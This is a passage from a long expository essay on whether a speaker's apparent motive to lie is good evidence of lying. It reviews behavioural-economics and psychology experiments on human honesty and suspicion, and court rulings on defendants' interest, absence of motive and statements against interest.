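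He suggests that studies with few speakers may happen to include many mismatched ones. This does not explain the first study, where both groups watched the same kind of denials from the same set of videos and the students with wide eyes judged them correctly. Mismatched speakers should have misled the more intuitive, trusting students at least as much. The second study had only about nine students for each combination of condition and speaker, so its results may be partly due to chance. Neither side has a good explanation for the first study, and showing whether the reversal is real would take a replication with many more speakers.

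Levine's general point fits the clock experiment, where the useless video lowered accuracy toward 50% but not below it. Squinting differs from the clock experiment in a way that matters for the projected motive model, because it may make people wary but doesn't show them what a speaker would gain by lying. The judges in the clock experiment knew exactly what each speaker would gain, and this knowledge kept most of their verdicts correct.

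### What else judges can learn from the situation

A judge can know more about a speaker than their behavior and incentive. Pete Blair, Levine and Shaw (2010) gave judges other background information in eight experiments, which Masip and Herrero summarize in *New Approaches in Deception Detection II. Active Interviewing Strategies and Contextual Information*. Judges who saw only behavior were right 57% of the time on average, and those who also had the background were right 75% of the time. Accuracy rose from 63% to 74% for truths and from 52% to 75% for lies.

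The background was information such as what people normally do in a situation, or facts from the preliminary investigation of a crime. Blair and colleagues also give the example of a company where money keeps disappearing except when one employee is on vacation. This pattern is good evidence about who is taking the money, but it has little to do with motive, since any employee would gain from stealing. The experiments therefore support checking statements against known facts more than judging people by their incentives.

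Judges also do not always use such information when they have it. In the first of the eight experiments, it did not improve their accuracy. It helped only after Blair and colleagues motivated judges to do well and pointed out what information was available and what it meant.

Information about why someone might lie can also make people too suspicious. O'Connor, Lyon and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond 50%*, found that adults were better at detecting children's lies when they knew about the event in question and possible coaching, but specific details of the coaching made them lean toward disbelief. In a second study, 100 adults who received a simpler description of the coaching did not lean toward disbelief and were only slightly less accurate.

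### Why an incentive seldom settles the matter

The incentive in the clock experiment was a perfect guide because every speaker followed it, which Bond and colleagues acknowledge is uncommon. Fifteen minutes with a clock is a mild penalty compared with many real pressures, but the lie was also easy to tell. It concerned a school course, hurt nobody, and would help the experiment, according to the instructor. When a lie would harm someone or offend the speaker's conscience, more people will refuse to tell it, and judges who go by the incentive will make more mistakes.

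The experiment's incentives were also unusual. Half of the speakers gained by lying and half by telling the truth, and the judges could see which incentive each speaker had. Bond and colleagues contrast this with a man on trial for murder who denies the crime. Like the car salesman, he would want to say the same thing whether or not it was true. To know whether his incentive is to lie or to tell the truth, the jury would first have to know whether he committed the murder.

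## How often people with a motive actually lie

A jury that can't tell whether a defendant's denial is true could still ask how often people in his position lie. An apparent motive would be strong evidence by itself if nearly everyone who could gain from a lie told one. But if most of them told the truth anyway, listeners who treated the motive as proof would wrongly disbelieve many honest speakers.

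### When the truth is inconvenient

Levine, Kim and Hamel (2010) ran three experiments on what they call the principle of veracity, the idea that people need a reason to deceive but not to be honest. In one experiment, 66 participants chose between honest and deceptive messages in situations where the researchers varied the motive. In another, 66 participants wrote their own messages. The third was the trivia game with 126 players. When the truth served the speaker's purpose, between 98.5% and 100% of the messages were honest. When the truth was a problem for the speaker, between 60.0% and 64.3% were deceptive.

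The first result supports the projected motive model's premise that people deceive for a reason. The second shows that more than a third of the people who had a reason to deceive still told the truth.

The 60% figure comes from the trivia game, where 18 of the 30 cheaters lied. It may be too high for people in general, because people who are willing to cheat are probably also more willing to lie. The other 96 players turned down the chance to cheat, so nobody knows how many of them would have lied if they had had something to hide.

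The figure also measures lying only among people who had something to hide, and a listener doesn't know who they are. Every student who denies cheating gains from being believed, whether or not they cheated, so the listener needs to know what share of all the denials were lies.

### What a denial was worth in the trivia game

There were 114 denials, 96 honest and 18 dishonest, so 16% of them were lies. Judges who watched recordings from the game were right about 56% of the honest denials and 53% of the dishonest ones. At those rates, they would have judged the full set of denials roughly as follows:

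| | Judged honest | Judged a lie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest denials | 54 | 42 | 96 |
| Dishonest denials | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| All denials | 62 | 52 | 114 |

The judges would call about 45% of the denials lies and be right about 56% of the time. Someone who believed every denial would be right 84% of the time. The judges' verdicts would also do very little to separate lies from true denials, because about 18% of the denials they called lies would be lies, compared with 14% of those they believed.

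This test is not quite fair to the judges, because they saw a different mix of tapes, including staged confessions, and the researchers had asked them to look for lies. If they assumed that about half of the denials were false, calling 45% of them lies was reasonable. Measuring accuracy also gives both kinds of error equal weight, which a university might not do. Believing everyone would miss all 18 liars, while acting on the judges' verdicts would catch 10 liars and accuse 42 honest students.

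Counting these 126 players, Levine has tested about 500 people with versions of the game. By Graham's approximate figures, 335 played fair and said so, 110 cheated and denied it, and 55 cheated and confessed. About 25% of the people who denied cheating were lying, so someone who believed every denial would be right about 75% of the time.

The original game also shows how much a self-serving statement can be worth. Before the interviews, the chance that any given player had cheated was 30 in 126, or 24%. Among players who denied it, the chance was 16%. A denial was therefore mild evidence of innocence, even though everyone had a motive to make one, because all of the innocent players denied cheating and only 60% of the cheaters did. In odds, the calculation is:

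odds of having cheated after a denial = (30 / 96) × (0.60 / 1.00) = 0.19

If every cheater had denied cheating, the denials would have been useless as evidence, and the chance that a player who denied it had cheated would have stayed at 24%. A denial would count against a player only if cheaters denied cheating more often than innocent players did, which was impossible here because every innocent player denied it. An apparent motive to lie can make a statement useless as evidence, but that alone does not make the opposite more likely.

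Motive was a better guide to which kind of statement might be false. All 18 lies in the original interviews were denials, and none of the 12 confessions was false. A listener who considered only the players' motives would know to look for lies among the denials but could not tell which denials were lies, because guilty and innocent players both gained from being believed.

### People who pass up the gain from lying

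Economists have measured lying in games where they set the exact gain from a lie. Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg analyze one such experiment, by Uri Gneezy (2005), in *Deception* (2013). One player, the sender, knew how much each of two options would pay both players. The sender told the other player, the receiver, which option would earn the receiver more, and could lie about it. The receiver, who knew none of the amounts, then chose an option. About 80% of receivers followed the message, and senders expected roughly that.

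Gneezy had other people choose between the same options without sending a message. Their choice took effect 80% of the time, to match the chance that a receiver would follow a message.

| Gain to the person deciding | Loss to the other person | Lied to get the gain | Took the gain when no lie was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 91% |

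In the last row, nearly everyone took the extra $10 when they could simply choose it, but only about half lied to get it. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 39 in 100 people wanted the money but would not lie for it. The speaker's gain is only part of what matters. It was $1 in both of the first two rows, yet senders lied half as often when the lie would cost the other person $10.

Battigalli and colleagues explain this pattern with a theory of guilt, in which people dislike giving others less than they expected:

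sender's satisfaction = sender's payoff − sensitivity to guilt × receiver's disappointment

The receiver's disappointment is the amount by which their payoff falls short of what they expected, or zero if it doesn't. A sender lies if the extra money outweighs the extra guilt. Only people who feel little guilt would cost someone else $10 to gain $1, so the theory predicts the fewest lies in that case. It predicts the most when both amounts are $10. The sender then gains ten times as much as when both are $1, but the receiver's disappointment is less than ten times as large, because some receivers expected less than the $15 maximum.

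The theory also implies that people can lie without guilt when nobody expects the truth. Battigalli and colleagues give the example of the poker player Phil Hellmuth, who writes that he never lies outside poker but lied to an opponent about the cards he had held. They suggest that low expectations of honesty partly explain why people lie so routinely when they sell used cars. If so, a commission is better evidence of lying in a trade where buyers already expect lies. However, they offer no data on car sales. They also acknowledge that some people dislike lying for its own sake, which would help explain why so many took the money but would not lie for it.

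Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, in *The Truth About Lies*, cite a 2009 study by Matthias Sutter, who found that some senders tell the truth because they expect the receiver not to believe it. These senders also mean to deceive, so the share of false messages understates how many people tried to mislead.

Many other experiments use a die or a coin. Participants roll or flip in private and report the result, and a higher number or the winning side pays more. Researchers can't prove that any one person lied, but they can compare the group's reports with what chance would produce. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 such studies, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On a scale where 0 is the average if everyone tells the truth and 1 is the average if everyone claims the largest payment, the actual average was 0.234. Participants therefore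 passed up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

If 100 people each flip a coin, about 50 will get the losing side. An average of 0.234 means that about 12 of those 50 claim to have won and the other 38 admit that they lost, though they could have lied safely. Even in the countries with the most lying, participants gave up about half of the possible gain. In experiments where people reported many coin flips, Abeler and colleagues found that fewer than one in 20 claimed to have won every time.

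Some participants lied only a little. In nearly all experiments with a six-sided die, more than a sixth of participants reported a five, although a six would have paid more. Those who lied may have thought that a six would look suspicious. Abeler and colleagues' own experiments suggest that people care about both being honest and being seen as honest. Listeners who treat the most profitable claim as the most suspicious will miss liars like these.

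Experiments have given mixed results on whether larger rewards produce more lies. Raising the reward for a die roll or coin flip from a few cents to $50 made little difference, but Gneezy's senders lied three times as often when their gain rose from $1 to $10 and the other player's loss stayed at $10. Gerlach and colleagues pooled 565 experiments, including both kinds, and found that dishonesty depends on the size of the reward and the effects on other people. They also found that the conclusions depended partly on the task, that people were more dishonest in laboratory than in field studies, and that publication bias had probably distorted almost every measure. The rate of lying in one game is therefore a poor estimate of how often salesmen or suspects lie.

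### Liars who need to be believed

In most of the die and coin experiments, the researchers pay people for whatever result they report. But ordinary liars usually gain only if someone believes them. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia tested whether this difference matters in *Why Don't People Lie More?* (2025). They let 276 students choose between describing a real news story on video and making one up, under four payment schemes.

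| Payment for a true video | Payment for a false video | Condition for payment | Chose to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | A viewer believes the video | 6% |
| $10 | $20 | A viewer believes the video | 33% |
| $10 | $10 | None | 10% |
| $10 | $20 | None | about 81% |

Gneezy and Serra-Garcia conclude that people often tell the truth because they expect it to be more convincing than lying. In an earlier experiment, 100 students recorded true and false videos and predicted that viewers would believe 67% of the true ones and 51% of the false ones. Viewers believed 56% of the true ones and 52% of the false ones, so telling the truth was hardly more persuasive.

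This mistake cannot fully explain the students' choices. By their predictions, a true video would earn $6.70 on average (0.67 × $10) and a false one $10.20 (0.51 × $20), yet two thirds of the students whose pay depended on being believed chose the truth. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia can account for the choices if students also moderately disliked lying and risk. The 81% may also be inflated, because students whose pay did not depend on a viewer may have seen inventing a story as an assignment rather than a lie. Even so, the results suggest that a speaker who has to convince someone is less likely to lie than one who is paid just to say something.

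A few students made up a story even when doing so paid no more than telling the truth. This somewhat conflicts with the near-perfect honesty that Levine, Kim and Hamel found, though these students may have preferred inventing a story to summarizing one.

### Lies in daily life

Money is an unusual reason to lie outside such experiments. Bella DePaulo and colleagues (1996), whose study Graham describes, had 77 students and 70 other adults keep diaries of their lies for a week. The students recorded about two lies a day and the others about one. Most of the lies served the liar, but usually by winning esteem, affection or respect rather than money or other material rewards. A listener who looks only for material motives will therefore find none for most everyday lies.

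When Kim Serota, Levine and others reanalyzed the diaries and their own surveys, they found that most people hardly ever lie and a few lie often. The same apparent motive is therefore much stronger evidence of lying from some speakers than from others, but a stranger can seldom tell who lies often.

### Odds and self-projection in a card game

Since motive alone rarely separates true statements from false ones, a listener needs other information, such as how likely the claim was to begin with. Sarah Zheng, Liron Rozenkrantz and Tali Sharot tested how people combine the two in *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues*. They ran three online experiments with 102, 108 and 100 people, who played many rounds of a card game:

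1. The player and a partner saw the same seven cards, some red and some blue.
2. The computer picked a card at random for each of them, and neither could see which card the other had.
3. Each reported the color of their own card. Someone who reported blue won a point from someone who reported red, and two reports of the same color were a tie.
4. The player saw both reports and rated the partner's honesty on a six-point scale.

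The partner's report came from someone who had played earlier, often a different person in each round, so players could not judge their partner by face, voice or reputation.

Everyone had the same motive to report blue, but how suspicious a blue report should be depended on how many cards were blue. Suppose that people who draw red falsely report blue half the time. If six of the seven cards are blue, 6/7 of draws lead to honest blue reports and 1/7 × 1/2 = 1/14 lead to false ones, so about 8% of blue reports are lies. If only one card is blue, those shares are 1/7 and 6/7 × 1/2 = 3/7, so 75% are lies. A red report is almost certainly honest in both cases, since falsely reporting red could only hurt the speaker.

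The researchers measured how strongly four cues predicted players' suspicion. The first, general surprise, was 1 minus the share of cards in the reported color, so a blue report when three of the seven cards were blue scored 4/7, or 0.57. The second combined surprise with the partner's motive by making that number positive if the partner reported blue and negative if the partner reported red. The other two were whether the player had lost the round and whether the player had lied in it.

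The researchers then fitted the same kind of model to predict whether each report was true, instead of how the players rated it. They called the result an accurate lie detector, though it still made mistakes. Its weights show how much each cue should have counted, and the table lists them for the three experiments in order.

| Cue | Weight in players' suspicion | Weight in the accurate detector |
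|---|---|---|
| Surprise in the partner's favor | 0.354, 0.345, 0.310 | 0.295, 0.329, 0.305 |
| General surprise | 0.197, 0.186, 0.194 | 0.313, 0.351, 0.336 |
| Player lost the round | 0.053, 0.050, 0.087 | 0, 0, 0.025 |
| Player lied in the round | 0.043, 0.090, 0.079 | 0, 0, 0 |

Players gave general surprise too little weight, although in the first experiment the margins of error overlapped slightly. They gave too much weight to losing, which is little help in judging a partner's honesty once the odds and the reported color are known. They were also more suspicious in rounds where they had lied themselves, although their own lying had no bearing on whether the partner was lying. The researchers call this self-projection, using one's own conduct to guess at someone else's.

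But the paper's title makes the players sound worse than they were. They relied most on a cue that combined the odds with the partner's motive, and they gave it about the right weight. Self-projection had little influence by comparison. Players who projected more were not detectably worse at spotting lies, while those who paid more attention to the odds were better at it.

In the second experiment, half of the reports were lies. Players caught 47% of the lies and wrongly suspected 21% of the honest reports, so they were right about 63% of the time, well above the 54% that is typical when people watch strangers. In the first experiment, only about a quarter of the reports were lies, and players were right about 71% of the time. Like the judges of the denials, they would have done better to believe everyone, since they would then have been right about 75% of the time.

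People who lied more in the game were also more suspicious of others. They may have assumed that others behaved as they did, or they may have lied because they thought everyone else was lying. Players in the second experiment saw twice the share of lies that players in the first did and became more suspicious, but they did not lie significantly more (28% of rounds against 23%). This is some evidence against the idea that suspicion makes people lie, although the two groups played at different times.

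The third experiment changed the players' own incentive. Each point was worth £5 in one half of the game and £0.01 in the other, while partners lied equally often in both. Players lied more and were more suspicious when they were playing for £5. The researchers take this as evidence of self-projection, but in their own analysis, the players' lying accounts for only a small part of the increase in suspicion, 0.004 out of 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. The projected motive model could simply explain much of the rest. The researchers had told players only about their own stakes, so many may have assumed that their partners were also playing for £5. Those players would have been more suspicious because of this assumed motive, although their partners had actually played for pennies.

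## Honest speakers who appear to have a motive

Partners in the card game could report only a color, so those who drew blue and said so could not show they were honest. Outside the game, an honest person with an apparent motive to lie can usually give a fuller account, so listeners can consider how it sounds as well as what the speaker would gain by making it up.

### An accuser with a grudge

In *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings*, Schemmel, Steinhagen and colleagues (2020) had 300 German speakers read a statement by Ms. K., who accused her coworker Mr. H. of trying to sexually assault her in her office after hours. Some readers first learned that Mr. H. thought she wanted revenge because he had won a promotion over her, and that she had shouted at him after an argument two days earlier. Others learned that the two worked together without conflict and that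 Ms. K. had recently been promoted. A third group learned only that she had accused him.

The researchers also varied the account, using criteria-based content analysis. This method involves scoring accounts for features such as unexpected complications, remembered conversation, spontaneous corrections and admissions of forgetting. Research suggests that true accounts contain more of these features on average than invented ones, though experts who use the method also consider the rest of the case.

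All three versions told the same story, the rich one in 992 words, the medium one in 528 and the thin one in 297. Each participant read one version, rated its content on five questions, and then judged it on a four-point scale from fabricated to true. The table shows how many chose one of the two answers on the "true" side.

| What readers knew about a motive | Rich account | Medium account | Thin account |
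|---|---|---|---|
| She had a grudge | 88% | 59% | 52% |
| She had no grudge | 94% | 91% | 74% |
| Nothing | 82% | 88% | 84% |

Readers who knew nothing about a motive believed all three versions about equally often. Those who knew of the grudge believed the medium and thin accounts about 30 percentage points less often, but believed the rich one no less often. The researchers had expected the grudge to matter most for the medium account, whose quality was ambiguous, but it mattered just as much for the thin one.

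Among the readers who learned that there was no grudge, 26 of the 35 who read the thin account (74%) believed it. The paper's abstract gives a figure of 82% or more for both groups that had no reason to suspect a grudge, but this is correct only for the readers who knew nothing.

The grudge had no clear effect on how readers rated the content. On a scale from 5 to 25, ratings averaged 17.7 among readers who knew of the grudge and 18.4 among those who knew nothing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Schemmel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Glynis Bogaard and others in which background information did change both content ratings and belief. But that experiment compared damaging information about the witness, such as a history of lying, with damaging information about the accused. It had no neutral group, so it could not show which of the two had the effect.

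### Whether the grudge made readers more careful

Schemmel and colleagues conclude that the grudge made readers consider the quality of the account. This fits one of the two roles Levine gives motives, in which a motive makes listeners suspicious and their suspicion leads them to examine the message. If the grudge alone had convinced readers that Ms. K. was lying, they should have doubted the rich account too.

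The experiment can't show that suspicious readers looked more closely, because every reader had to rate the content before judging whether it was true. Readers who knew nothing about a motive rated the thin account lower than the rich one, 16.6 against 19.4, but believed both equally often. They noticed the difference but didn't use it to judge whether the account was true. The grudge seems to have changed how much readers relied on the detail, rather than whether they noticed it.

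There is also a simpler explanation, similar to the model that Street and colleagues fitted to their trivia players. The grudge may have reduced the odds of belief by the same proportion for every account:

odds of belief with a grudge = 0.3 × odds of belief without one

Among readers who learned that there was no grudge, 32 believed the rich account and 2 did not, so the odds of belief were 16 to 1. Multiplying by 0.3 gives odds of 4.8 to 1, or 83% belief. The same calculation gives 75% for the medium account and 46% for the thin one. The actual figures were 88%, 59% and 52%, and with only 31 to 35 readers in each group, chance could explain the differences. On this explanation, most readers believed the rich account despite the grudge because nearly everyone believed it without one.

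However, the explanation fails if the baseline is the readers who knew nothing. Their belief in the rich account was 82%. The grudge should have cut this to about 58%, but belief did not fall. The study was too small to show which group is the better baseline.

The versions that readers saw also differed in other ways that complicate the result. Only readers who learned of the grudge learned that Mr. H. denied everything, so some of their doubt may have come from his denial. In the rich account, Ms. K. criticized herself and excused Mr. H. A woman who wanted revenge would be unlikely to make excuses for him, so these remarks may have made the grudge less convincing. The rich account was also more than three times as long as the thin one, and the researchers acknowledge that length alone may have mattered.

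The readers were nearly all students with an average age of 23. About 82% were women, and about two thirds studied psychology. Police officers or jurors might well respond differently to an accusation of sexual assault.

The researchers wrote all three accounts, so none was true or false, and the experiment doesn't show whether knowing about the grudge improved readers' judgment. The researchers think it might have, since true accounts tend to be richer in detail. But an honest woman may remember little or prefer to say little. The results suggest that her brief account will convince only about half of readers like these if they know she has quarreled with the man she accuses, compared with more than four in five if they don't.

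### Honest people who lie to look honest

People can overcome suspicion by adding detail or by replacing a convenient truth with a less convenient lie. In *Lying to appear honest*, Choshen-Hillel, Shaw and Caruso (2020) tested whether people tell such lies when the truth favors them so much that others might not believe it. Neuroscience News' *People may lie to appear honest* describes several of their experiments in detail.

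In one, 115 Israeli lawyers imagined telling a client that a case would take between 60 and 90 billable hours. The client would have no way of knowing how long it took. Half of the lawyers then imagined that they had worked 90 hours, and 18% said they would bill for fewer. Some explained that the client might otherwise think they had cheated. The other half imagined that they had worked 60 hours, and 17% said they would bill for more.

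The average bills were 88 hours in the first group and 62.5 in the second. If everyone else billed honestly, those who lied downward took off about 11 hours each and those who lied upward added about 15. Both would then have billed 75 to 79 hours, close to the middle of the estimate. A client who saw only a moderate bill could not tell whether the lawyer had underbilled or overbilled.

The researchers found a similar pattern with travel expenses. They asked 201 American adults to imagine working for a company that paid for up to 400 miles of driving a month, where most employees claimed 280 to 320. Participants who were told they had driven 300 miles reported the truth. Of those told they had driven 400, 12% reported less, and the group's average claim was 384. This implies that those who underreported cut roughly 130 miles on average, to about 270, slightly below the range most employees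 claimed.

People lose nothing by giving up imaginary money, so the experiment with real payments is better evidence. In it, 149 Israeli students played dice and coin games in private on a computer and earned about 15 cents for each win they reported. The researchers had rigged the program so that half of the students won every time. Of the students who always won, 24% reported fewer wins than they had, compared with 4% of the students whose results were random. That 4% is about what one would expect in an ordinary game. In *Nudging enforcers*, an experiment on how people punish lies, 2.4% of participants underreported a die roll at first and 3.7% did so when they could revise their reports.

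Some of the students may have thought the program was broken and felt uncomfortable taking money for an error. But any who feared that a perfect score would look suspicious were right. In two further studies, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues found that other people do suspect such reports.

This suspicion is reasonable even if few people cheat. Suppose that 10,000 people each flip a coin eight times and that 2% of them, or 200 people, will claim eight wins whatever happens. Among the other 9,800, about 38 will really win every time, since the chance is 1 in 256. A listener who hears someone claim eight wins can therefore reasonably think that the person is probably one of the 200. The 38 honest winners can't prove that they're telling the truth, and some of them may prefer to claim six or seven wins.

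These experiments show that speakers expect listeners to consider what a speaker has to gain, and that some speakers will give up part of that gain to avoid suspicion. Such lies also make motive a less reliable guide for listeners, because a speaker who gives up some of the possible gain may still be lying.

A statement against the speaker's own interest may even come from someone who is lying for profit elsewhere. In *Lying to appear honest*, Barron (2019) gave people several chances to lie for different amounts of money. They lied to their own disadvantage when little was at stake, apparently to make their profitable lies about larger amounts look more honest. A listener who took the small sacrifices as proof of good character would have trusted people who were lying about the larger amounts.

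But some people who underreport may be unusually honest in other respects. *Dishonesty as a signal of trustworthiness* examined die rolls by 3,137 people who had also taken a test of Honesty-Humility, a personality trait that includes sincerity and fairness. Among the tenth with the highest scores, an estimated 28% of those who rolled a six, the most profitable number, reported a different number, compared with 5% among the tenth with the lowest scores. The 28% estimate is very uncertain, with a margin of error from 4% to 48%. The high scorers also reported too many threes and fours, which made the payments more equal, so they may have cared more about fairness than about looking honest.

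Choshen-Hillel thinks people would tell the truth despite looking dishonest if enough were at stake, as when an innocent person is on trial. A lawyer can seem less self-interested by billing for a few hours less than they worked, but a defendant who admits to part of a crime for the same reason risks a conviction.

### Defendants who testify

Every defendant who pleads not guilty has an interest in being acquitted, and jurors can easily see it. Judges in many courts tell jurors that they may consider a witness's interest in the outcome. Giving jurors the same instruction about a defendant is more controversial, and American appeals courts have overturned convictions because of how trial judges worded the instruction.

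FindLaw's *United States of America v. Juan Solano* is one such ruling. In 2016 customs officers found cocaine in a shipping container in Brooklyn, removed it, and let the container go so agents could follow it. Juan Solano, a truck driver for about 20 years, picked up the container. Before leaving, he called a federal agent he knew from an earlier case to ask whether there was a problem with it, and he later texted the agent the delivery address. The main question at trial was whether he knew about the drugs when he picked up the container.

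Officers testified that Solano had admitted knowing, but Solano testified that he never said so. Nobody had recorded the interview, and the only known notes from it did not mention drugs, so the jury had to decide whom to believe. The trial judge told them that any witness who stood to benefit from the verdict had a motive to lie, and that they should accept such a witness's testimony "with great care." The judge added that many people would tell the truth regardless of their interest. The jury acquitted Solano of conspiracy but convicted him of attempted possession, and he received a 42-month sentence.

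The appeals court threw out the conviction, relying on a distinction it had drawn in *United States v. Gaines* (2006). All defendants have a strong interest in the outcome, but only the guilty have a motive to lie about what they did. "An innocent defendant has a motive to testify truthfully," the court wrote. A judge who tells jurors that a defendant's interest creates a motive to lie has therefore assumed that the defendant is guilty, which is what the trial is supposed to determine.

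The same was true of denials in the trivia game. Solano's interest in acquittal might have made his denial weak evidence of innocence, but could not make it evidence of guilt.

The court still let jurors consider a witness's interest, but recommended that judges mention it only in their general instructions about witnesses and then tell jurors to evaluate the defendant's testimony the same way as anyone else's. Solano's lawyers had proposed wording of this kind, which would have let jurors consider "any interest, bias, or prejudice," along with a witness's memory, opportunity to observe, and manner while testifying. Even this more careful instruction could mislead jurors, because it invites them to judge demeanor, which is a poor guide to lying.

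The wording of a jury instruction matters less when other evidence is strong. The same court has let convictions stand after similar instructions because it thought the jury would have convicted anyway. It was more concerned in the case of a defendant named Tapia (also on FindLaw), where the main issue was whether Tapia had known that a bottle contained cocaine, and Tapia was the only defense witness.

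The court needed only a reasonable probability that the instruction had affected the verdict to overturn Solano's conviction, so the case is not evidence of how jurors respond. The responses of readers who learned of Ms. K.'s grudge give some reason to think that pointing out a motive matters, but the grudge was new information to them, whereas a juror already knows that a defendant wants to be acquitted. A judge who gives a neutral instruction doesn't endorse the idea that this wish makes the defendant a liar, but jurors may still infer it.

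Other countries set different limits. Australia's High Court held in 2011 that judges should not even invite jurors to test an accused person's evidence by the accused's interest in the outcome, because doing so distracts from whether the prosecution has proved its case. Canada is less strict. The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Briscoe (M.E.) et al* (2010) concerned Joseph Laboucan. The judge who convicted him of murder had disbelieved him partly because he had "a very great motive to be untruthful."

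The Supreme Court agreed that this kind of reasoning is usually unhelpful, and pointed out that an innocent person has even more interest in an acquittal than a guilty one. But it restored the conviction that a lower court had overturned, because Laboucan had argued that every main witness against him had a motive to lie. An absolute rule against such reasoning would have let him attack their motives while protecting him from any question about his own. That objection is fair, although the two kinds of motive are not quite the same. Every defendant, guilty or innocent, wants to be acquitted, whereas an accomplice who blames someone else to get a lighter sentence has a particular reason to lie that an uninvolved witness would lack.

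### Accusers without a known motive

Courts also have to decide whether an accuser's apparent lack of a reason to lie should count in the accuser's favor. The projected motive model would predict that people count it that way, but doing so can put unfair pressure on the defendant, who may have no idea why someone would make a false accusation.

In *Andre Aaron Gerrard v. Her Majesty the Queen* (2022), the Supreme Court of Canada said that, as a matter of common sense, the lack of a known motive to lie can count in an accuser's favor. But it warned that judges must not require the defendant to explain why the accuser would lie, and that they must distinguish between having no evidence of a motive and having evidence that there was none. Evidence that there was no motive is a stronger sign of honesty, though neither is conclusive.

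The readers of Ms. K.'s statement hardly made this distinction. Those who learned that she got along with Mr. H. had evidence against a motive, while those who knew nothing had no evidence either way. Yet across the three accounts combined, 86% of the first group and 85% of the second believed her. When the researchers asked what the background information suggested about a motive, readers who had received almost none tended to answer that it suggested there was none. They apparently treated the lack of information as reassuring.

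Judges find the distinction hard too. The Ontario Court of Appeal, in a ruling that judges-juges.ca summarizes, called it "not easily digestible." The law professor David Tanovich (2022), in *A Principled Approach to Assessing the Absence of Motive to Lie*, notes that a surprising number of appeals have depended on when judges may consider the absence of a motive and how much weight to give it. He describes the Supreme Court's answer in *Gerrard* as somewhat cryptic.

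### Statements against interest

American evidence law makes an exception for some statements because the speaker had a reason not to make them. Federal courts normally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the trial that one side offers as evidence that its contents are true. One reason is that nobody can cross-examine the speaker in front of the jury. Under Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a court can admit such a statement if the speaker is unavailable and the statement was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. Typical examples are admissions of a debt or a crime.

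The rule requires more than motive when a statement offered in a criminal case exposes the speaker to prosecution. Other circumstances must also clearly support the statement's trustworthiness. This precaution is sensible because people sometimes confess falsely to protect someone else. It does not apply to a defendant's own confession, which prosecutors can usually introduce under a separate rule, whether or not it was against the defendant's interest.

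The Supreme Court narrowed the exception in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had found cocaine in a car driven by Reginald Harris, who admitted that he was transporting it but said that it belonged to Fredel Williamson. Harris then refused to testify at Williamson's trial. The Court held that the exception covers only the remarks that incriminate the speaker, and not others made in the same confession. Harris's admission that he was transporting the cocaine was against his interest, although he could hardly deny having it once the police had found it. Naming Williamson may have helped him, because he could hope for a lighter sentence in return.

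## Speakers who argue for or against their own interest

In Williamson's case, the Supreme Court distinguished what Harris said against his own interest from what might have helped him. Psychologists have tested whether ordinary listeners make a similar distinction. They usually have a speaker argue for or against his own interest, then measure how much he persuades listeners.

### A criminal on the courts and a candidate on pollution

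*On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, reports the best-known test of whether speakers are more persuasive when they argue against their own interest. Students read what looked like a newspaper interview in which either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor argued that prosecutors and courts should have more power, or less. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for less power, which would have benefited him, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for more.

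When a criminal calls for weaker courts, a listener can explain the opinion by the criminal's self-interest. The criminal would say so whether or not the courts were too harsh, so his opinion reveals little about them. But if he calls for stronger courts, he is arguing against his own interest, and the listener has to look for another explanation. The most likely one is that the criminal has seen how the courts work and really thinks they are too weak. Psychologists call the loss of trust in the first case discounting and the gain in the second augmentation.

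The criminal also argued for different things in the two interviews, and students may have found one view easier to accept. Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, describes how Alice Eagly, Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) avoided this problem by keeping the speaker's position the same and changing his interest.

Participants read about a small town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or make gradual changes and risk ruining the river permanently. The researchers described the issue so that participants started out neutral. A lawyer running for mayor then gave a campaign speech. The speech always took the environmental side, but the researchers varied the lawyer's past and his audience.

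| What participants knew about the candidate | How they judged his speech |
|---|---|
| He had ties to environmental interests | Sincere but biased, and less persuasive |
| He had ties to industry | More persuasive |
| He was speaking to environmentalists and tourism businesses | Insincere, and less persuasive |
| He was speaking to company workers | More persuasive |

The audience conditions are the better test of the projected motive model, because a candidate who tells voters what they want to hear has an apparent motive to misstate his views. Participants called him insincere, as the model predicts. Eagly and colleagues also asked what had influenced his position, and when he agreed with the audience, participants named its opinion as an important cause. The confession studies provide no such evidence of what judges were thinking.

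The candidate with environmental ties was also less persuasive, but participants thought his background had distorted his view of the problem, not that he was lying. People can therefore reject a message because of the speaker's interests without doubting the speaker's honesty. This makes the criminal's failure to persuade anyone ambiguous, since students may have thought he was lying or that he sincerely resented the courts.

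Most, but not all, of the similar experiments that Wood reviews found that speakers gain trust by saying something unexpected. Speaking against one's interest may help a speaker more than speaking for it hurts. In Koeske and Crano (1968), a speaker who took the expected side was slightly less credible than one about whom listeners had no expectations, but just as persuasive. Similarly, confessions on the cheating tapes earned much more trust than usual, while denials earned only a little less.

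The inference is also weaker than it looks, because it assumes that the facts are the only plausible reason for an unwelcome message. A candidate who scolds company workers may hope that a reporter will quote him to everyone else. He may also want a reputation for candor, like the people in Barron's experiment who lied to their own disadvantage over small sums to make their larger lies believable. Wood adds that if a position is far from what listeners already think, they may refuse to believe that the facts could support it and look for a bias instead, even if the speaker seems to have argued against his own interest.

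### When children begin to discount self-serving claims

In *The Development of Cynicism*, Candice Mills and Frank Keil (2005) studied how early this reasoning appears. They told short stories to sixty children in three groups, with average ages of 6, 8 and 10. In one story, recounted by Jarrett (2005) in *You would say that*, a boy called Michael runs a race for a prize. The result is unclear, and Michael claims either that he won or that he lost. The children rated how much they believed him from 1 to 5.

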